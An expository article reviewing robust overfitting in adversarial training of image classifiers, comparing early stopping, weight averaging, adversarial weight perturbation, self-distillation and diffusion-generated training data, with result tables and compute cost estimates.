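The checkpoint with the best robust accuracy may also have lower clean accuracy than the last one. In the 110-epoch run, keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points. The early checkpoint is still the better choice if both count equally, but someone who rarely expects an attack might prefer the last one. The validation rule can reflect this preference by maximising a weighted average of the two scores. Stopping early helps less at small radii, since Wei and colleagues found only a mild decline in robust accuracy at 2/255.

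Early stopping can't make up for a poor training schedule, because it can only choose among the checkpoints that the run produces. Rice and colleagues varied the starting learning rate while keeping the rate after the cut at 0.01. The lowest robust error in each run was 46.7% with a starting rate of 0.1, 48.7% with 0.3 and 51.0% with 0.5. Even at its best checkpoint, the run that started at 0.5 was about as bad as a well-tuned run that had overfitted.

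The best time to stop also depends on other training settings, such as weight decay. Pang and colleagues found that networks with a smaller weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. When they cut the learning rate before overfitting could begin, the larger weight decay still gave the more robust network. A stopping epoch copied from another paper may therefore be wrong even for the same dataset and architecture.

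Stopping at a fixed epoch is even riskier when the training data changes. With 20 million synthetic images, Wang and colleagues found the best checkpoint near the end of every run, even at 2,400 epochs, so a rule based on their runs without synthetic data would have stopped training far too soon. A patience rule adapts to such cases, but it would stop before the second improvement that can follow a decline after about 1,000 epochs.

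### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly choose checkpoints by robust accuracy on held-out images, then use a stronger attack for the final score. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) runs PGD on the validation set after every epoch, then uses both AutoAttack and its self-adjusting version of PGD at the end. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for both the best checkpoint on a validation set and the last one.

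Newer optimisers have not removed the need for early stopping. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) examines Muon, which adjusts each weight update so that no single direction dominates it. Muon made faster progress early in training, but in several runs the last checkpoint was much less robust than the best one. The paper recommends early stopping based on robust validation accuracy. Its networks have to withstand perturbations under several kinds of limit, but training samples only some of these kinds at a time. The validation attack should therefore cover all of them, because a network can stay robust to one kind while losing robustness to another.

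The choice of checkpoint also matters when one network trains another. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, students overfitted less when they learned from the best checkpoint of a teacher with the same design, and more when they learned from its last checkpoint. Publishing only the last checkpoint can therefore lead to more overfitting in networks that use it as a teacher.

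## Can robust overfitting be prevented without stopping early?

Unlike early stopping, a change to training could also make the best checkpoint more robust. This is a separate goal from reducing the later decline in robustness, because a network that never becomes very robust can only decline slightly. ReBAT, which rebalances the trainer and the attack, and BETA, which changes the attacker's objective, both nearly eliminated the decline. However, ReBAT reduced clean accuracy somewhat, and BETA required far more compute.

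### Penalties, augmentation and unlabelled images

Rice and colleagues tried five standard remedies for overfitting with PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

- An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss.
- An ℓ2 penalty, also known as weight decay, adds the sum of their squares.
- Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image.
- Mixup blends pairs of images, along with their labels.
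- Semi-supervised training adds 500,000 unlabelled images from the Tiny Images collection, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier.

The table gives robust error at the best strength they found for each method, with early stopping for comparison:

| Method | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.2 | 18.2% |
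| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 | 15.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 8.8 | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 | 23.3% |
| Unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 6.9 | 23.0% |

In the ℓ2 row, the main table in the arXiv version repeats 55.2 where the rise should be. The appendix gives the rise as 8.8, but it also gives the final error as 51.4%, which would make the rise only 5.0, so the final error is less certain than the other figures.

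Neither the penalties nor the augmentations beat early stopping. Cutout and mixup made the decline smaller, but their best checkpoints were within half a point of the best checkpoint trained without them. Weak penalties didn't prevent the decline, and strong ones did so only by keeping the network from learning much, which left its training and test errors equally high.

Unlike the other methods, adding unlabelled images lowered the best robust error, by 6.5 points. The final error was still no better than with early stopping alone, but Rice and colleagues attribute this mainly to instability rather than robust overfitting. Robust error had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five epochs. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is only about 0.5 points, so most of that variation must have come from changes in the network between epochs. This method needed early stopping to show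 its benefit because keeping a good checkpoint avoids the epochs with high error.

### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

Here θ is the current weights and τ is a decay rate just below 1. With τ = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 updates. Averaging takes almost no extra compute, and the final network uses the averaged weights θ′.

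Weight averaging alone does not prevent robust overfitting. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that the averaged network also lost robustness after the learning rate fell, because the older, more robust weights contribute less and less to the average. In the ReBAT experiments, averaging did not reduce the decline either.

Augmentation and averaging work much better together. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a wide residual network with TRADES for 400 epochs and chose every checkpoint on validation images. They tested it with AutoAttack plus another targeted attack:

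| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random crops (the usual choice) | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, kept robust accuracy steady after the learning rate fell, but did not raise the best accuracy by itself. Weight averaging then added about 5 points with CutMix, compared with less than 1 point with random crops.

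Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by comparing averaging to an ensemble, a group of networks that pool their predictions. An ensemble works best when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes. They took three snapshots from one CutMix run, all with similar robust accuracy. On the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made.

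They also varied how far back the average reached. With random crops, the best decay rate was 0.9925, which covers roughly the last 130 updates, or a little over one epoch. Longer averages did worse because they included too many weights from different stages of the decline. With CutMix, longer averages were always better. This is good evidence that averaging benefits from a remedy for the decline more than it remedies the decline itself.

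Mixup also prevented the decline, but its best accuracy was lower, and with averaging it beat random crops by only 0.91 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that Mixup's blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, while CutMix's pasting preserves it within each patch. On SVHN, CutMix added only 0.5 points, which they expected because many of those images contain several digits.

With the largest network, CutMix and averaging reached 60.07% robust accuracy, 2.9 points more than random crops and averaging. With ResNet-18, the gain was 1.8 points, but clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower. Robust accuracy kept rising until the end of the CutMix runs, so ending them early to save compute would have reduced it.

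The benefit of averaging also varies with the training setup. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it added about 6 points to PGD training, far more than Rebuffi and colleagues saw with random crops. Dong, Liu and Shang point out that the effect of averaging on the decline may depend strongly on when it starts and on the decay rate.

### Perturbing the weights as well as the images

Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, trains a network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as its inputs. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, write the objective as

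min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), where ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

Here w is the network's weights, v is a change to them, and ρ is the average worst-case loss from the min-max problem. The limit γ is usually 0.005 or 0.01, so each layer's weights may change by at most 0.5% or 1% of their length. A relative limit makes sense because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can leave the network's output unchanged.

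One training step goes as follows:

1. Attack the batch of images with ten-step PGD, as usual.
2. Compute the weight gradient on the attacked images and move the weights a short distance uphill, to w + v.
3. Compute the weight gradient again at w + v, on the same attacked images.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary training step using the gradient from line 3.

The image attack finds a separate change for each image, while v must raise the average loss over the whole batch. The extra forward and backward pass takes about 3 units of compute. A ten-step PGD training step already takes 23 to 33 units, so this would add 9% to 13%. Wu, Xia and Wang measured about 8% more training time. Taking more steps on the weights made almost no difference to robustness.

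They compared PGD training with and without AWP, using PreActResNet-18 for 200 epochs. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at the best and last checkpoints:

| Dataset and limit | PGD training | Fall | With AWP | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79% to 44.44% | 8.35 | 55.39% to 54.73% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22% to 20.82% | 6.40 | 30.71% to 30.28% | 0.43 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36% to 44.49% | 8.87 | 59.12% to 55.87% | 3.25 |
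| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15% to 65.93% | 3.22 | 72.69% to 72.08% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33% to 35.27% | 6.06 | 45.60% to 44.66% | 0.94 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87% to 65.03% | 1.84 | 72.57% to 67.73% | 4.84 |

AWP's last checkpoint was more robust than PGD training's best one in all six cases, so AWP without early stopping beat PGD training with it. On SVHN under the ℓ2 limit, though, AWP raised the best accuracy by 5.7 points and also made the decline from the best to the last checkpoint larger, so early stopping would still have been worthwhile there.

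The gains are smaller under AutoAttack. With a wide network on CIFAR-10, AWP raised the best accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. AWP added only 0.5 points to a method that already used 500,000 unlabelled images, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

### Does a flat minimum explain the gain?

The reason for perturbing the weights is an old idea about ordinary training. If the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, the weights are in a flat region, and a network in a flat region should do better on new data. A standard theorem gives a version of this for robust error:

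expected error on new data ≤ ρ(w) + { E[ρ(w + u)] − ρ(w) } + a term that depends on the amount of data

Here u is a random change to the weights, the expected error is averaged over such changes, and ρ counts mistakes on attacked training images instead of measuring cross-entropy. The term in braces is the average rise in error from these changes. AWP reduces the largest rise within its limit, which is at least as large as the average over the same region.

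Wu, Xia and Wang found that the flatness of the loss around the weights closely tracked robust overfitting. In one CIFAR-10 run, the loss was flat until the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, and then became steadily sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew. Earlier researchers had missed this link because they kept using adversarial examples made for the original weights. Those examples underestimate the worst-case loss once the weights have moved.

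However, a flat loss does not guarantee robustness. Of the methods the team compared, early-stopped PGD training had the flattest loss but not the highest test robustness. When training stopped early, the network had only about 60% robust accuracy on the training images, 20 points less than at the end of the full run. Flatness therefore helps predict the gap between training and test robustness, but high test robustness also requires high training robustness.

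AWP shows that changing the training procedure can improve both flatness and robustness, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But it doesn't isolate flatness as the cause, since training a network to withstand changes to its weights also makes individual images harder to memorise. With γ = 0.02, the loss was flattest and the gap between training and test robustness was smallest, but robustness fell on both sets.

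Random changes to the weights did not work as a substitute. They flattened the loss only when their norm was at least 60% of the weights' norm, and changes that large made the network hard to train.

### Softer labels from the network itself

Soft labels from a teacher network can also reduce robust overfitting. In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same architecture, so the benefit can't come from a larger or better one.

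Chen, Zhang and colleagues combined self-distillation with weight averaging in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (2021). AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes their loss as a weighted sum of three terms: the usual adversarial loss, a distillation loss from an adversarially trained teacher, and a distillation loss from an ordinary teacher. Weight averaging starts at the first cut in the learning rate, when robust overfitting usually begins.

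The abstract of their conference talk on SlidesLive (2021) reports larger gains in clean accuracy (3.72 to 6.68 points) than in robust accuracy (0.22 to 2.03 points). The method also requires two trained teachers before the main run. If all three networks train for the same number of epochs, with a ten-step attack where needed, the total compute is about 2.2 times that of PGD training alone.

Dong, Liu and Shang point out that the ordinary teacher and the averaging are not essential, since their tuned soft labels nearly removed the decline without either. The choice of robust teacher still matters. In Lee and Chung's experiments, student models overfitted far more when their teacher was overconfident.

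Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, removed the need for a separate teacher. Their method, ADR, uses the running average of the network's own weights. For each image, it mixes the averaged network's probabilities, P, with the one-hot label, y:

target = λ_i P + (1 − λ_i) y

The mixing weight λ_i starts from a shared value λ, which rises from 0.7 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 as the averaged network becomes more reliable. If that network gives a wrong class the highest probability, ADR lowers λ_i by the difference between that probability and the correct class's, so the correct class always has the highest probability in the target. For example, if λ is 0.9 and the averaged network gives the correct class 0.3 and a wrong class 0.5, λ_i is 0.7. The target then gives the correct class 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51 and the wrong class 0.7 × 0.5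 = 0.35.

ADR also flattens P more at the start of training than at the end, by dividing the network's scores by a constant that gradually falls. One extra forward pass per batch is enough to compute P, which adds about 4% to the compute of ten-step PGD training. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 at the best and last checkpoints:

| Dataset | Training method | Without ADR | Fall | With ADR | Fall |
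|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 48.81% to 43.19% | 5.62 | 50.38% to 47.18% | 3.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50.10% to 48.17% | 1.93 | 51.02% to 50.40% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 24.95% to 19.66% | 5.29 | 26.87% to 24.23% | 2.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.71% to 23.78% | 0.93 | 26.42% to 25.15% | 1.27 |

ADR raised the best accuracy in every row, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. With PGD training it only halved the decline, so the last checkpoint with ADR was still less robust than the best one without it. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, the best accuracy rose but the decline grew slightly. The right settings for λ and the flattening constant differ between datasets.

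Wu, Wang and Chen combined ADR with weight averaging and AWP, and their results show that the benefits overlap. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, averaging and AWP together raised the best accuracy by 1.91 points, ADR alone by 1.57, and all three by 2.37, well below the 3.48-point sum of the separate gains. On a wide network, adding ADR to the other two gained only 0.25 points. The three methods work differently, but they probably all limit the same memorisation late in training.

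### Training on generated images

Adding generated images to the training set has had the largest effect of any remedy. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image through a series of small denoising steps. Their generator for CIFAR-10 was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the extra images drew on no outside data. Each image was generated for a chosen class, which served as its label.

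Each training epoch still had 50,000 images, but 70% to 80% of every batch was generated. An epoch therefore took the same compute as before. The table shows how the amount of generated data changed a 400-epoch run of TRADES on a wide network, with accuracy measured under AutoAttack:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
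| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% | −0.11 |

The decline shrank steadily as generated images were added and was gone by 500,000. The best accuracy had risen by 8.4 points by then, and increasing the number to 20 million added only another 1.5. All the runs also used weight averaging and mild label smoothing, but without generated images, those two measures did not prevent a 9-point decline.

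Once the decline was gone, longer training helped instead of hurting. These runs used larger batches of 2,048 images:

| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.57% | 44.89% |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.13% | 44.58% |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69% | 63.84% |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66% | 65.63% |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.14% | 67.10% |
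| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31% | 67.30% |

Training for twice as long without generated images made both the best and the last checkpoint slightly worse. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs added 3.6 points, though the last 800 epochs added only 0.17 of that.

The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. With a million images from a generator limited to five denoising steps, robust accuracy was 57.78%. It rose to 63.35% with 20 steps, and using more than 20 did not improve it.

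Generated data also made augmentation beyond ordinary crops and flips unnecessary. With a million generated images, Wang, Pang and colleagues got 63.35% with crops and flips and 62.81% with CutMix, and no other augmentation they tried beat crops and flips. This fits the weight-averaging results, in which CutMix helped by preventing a decline, since CutMix would add little if generated images already prevented it.

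### What the extra robustness costs

The generator took 10.9 hours to make 5 million images on four A100 graphics processors, so 20 million would take about 44 hours. One epoch of training took 3.45 minutes on the same hardware. The table estimates the total for three of the runs above, leaving out the compute used to train the generator, which was already publicly available:

| Run | Generating images | Training | Total | Robust accuracy |
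|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images, stopped at epoch 86 | – | 5 hours | 5 hours | 54.57% |
| 20 million images, 400 epochs | 44 hours | 23 hours | 67 hours | 63.84% |
| 20 million images, 2,400 epochs | 44 hours | 138 hours | 182 hours | 67.30% |

The longest run took about 37 times as long as the early-stopped one and gained 12.7 points. Much of that gain is possible with less compute. Wang, Pang and colleagues generated 5 million images and kept the million that an ordinary classifier was most confident about. Generating and selecting them would take about 11 hours. Training on those million images for 400 epochs came within 1 point of the result from training on 20 million. Anyone training several networks on one dataset can also reuse the images.

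Early stopping remains the better choice when compute is limited, because it shortens training, whereas generated data makes longer training worthwhile. Larger networks need even more compute. The team's best model, with 267 million weights, trained for 2,000 epochs on eight A100s at nearly 10 minutes per epoch, or about two weeks in total.

### What generated data suggests about the cause

These results support explanations based on memorisation. As the amount of generated data grew, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images. A network that sees each image only a few times has to learn patterns that carry over to other images.

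Repeating the original images is not enough to cause robustness to decline. In the 2,400-epoch run, a fifth of every batch came from CIFAR-10, so the network saw each original image about 480 times. Without generated data, robustness began to fall after the network had seen each image 86 times. Fitting the originals in ways that didn't work for other images would probably have raised the loss on the generated images in every batch.

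The results also suggest that a low learning rate is not enough to cause robust overfitting. The rate fell to a low value in every run, but the decline vanished when there was enough data. The two runs without generated images peaked at epochs 86 and 88, although one schedule was twice as long and the learning rate was therefore at a different point in its cycle, so the number of passes over the data seems to have mattered more. This is only one pair of runs, and large batches make the updates less noisy, which has some of the same effect as a low learning rate.

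Wrong labels created by the attack can't be the whole explanation either. The attack should make some generated images ambiguous too, so a larger dataset would contain more wrong labels in total. If such labels cause the decline, they must do so mainly when the network trains on them often enough to memorise them.

What the generated images add is less clear, since the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs. At least on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training must have extracted much less from those photographs than it could have. A result on Tiny-ImageNet, which has only 500 training images per class, suggests that new information still matters. Robust accuracy was 21.56% in earlier work without generated data, 23.40% with a million images from a generator trained on Tiny-ImageNet alone, and 31.30% with a generator trained on all of ImageNet.
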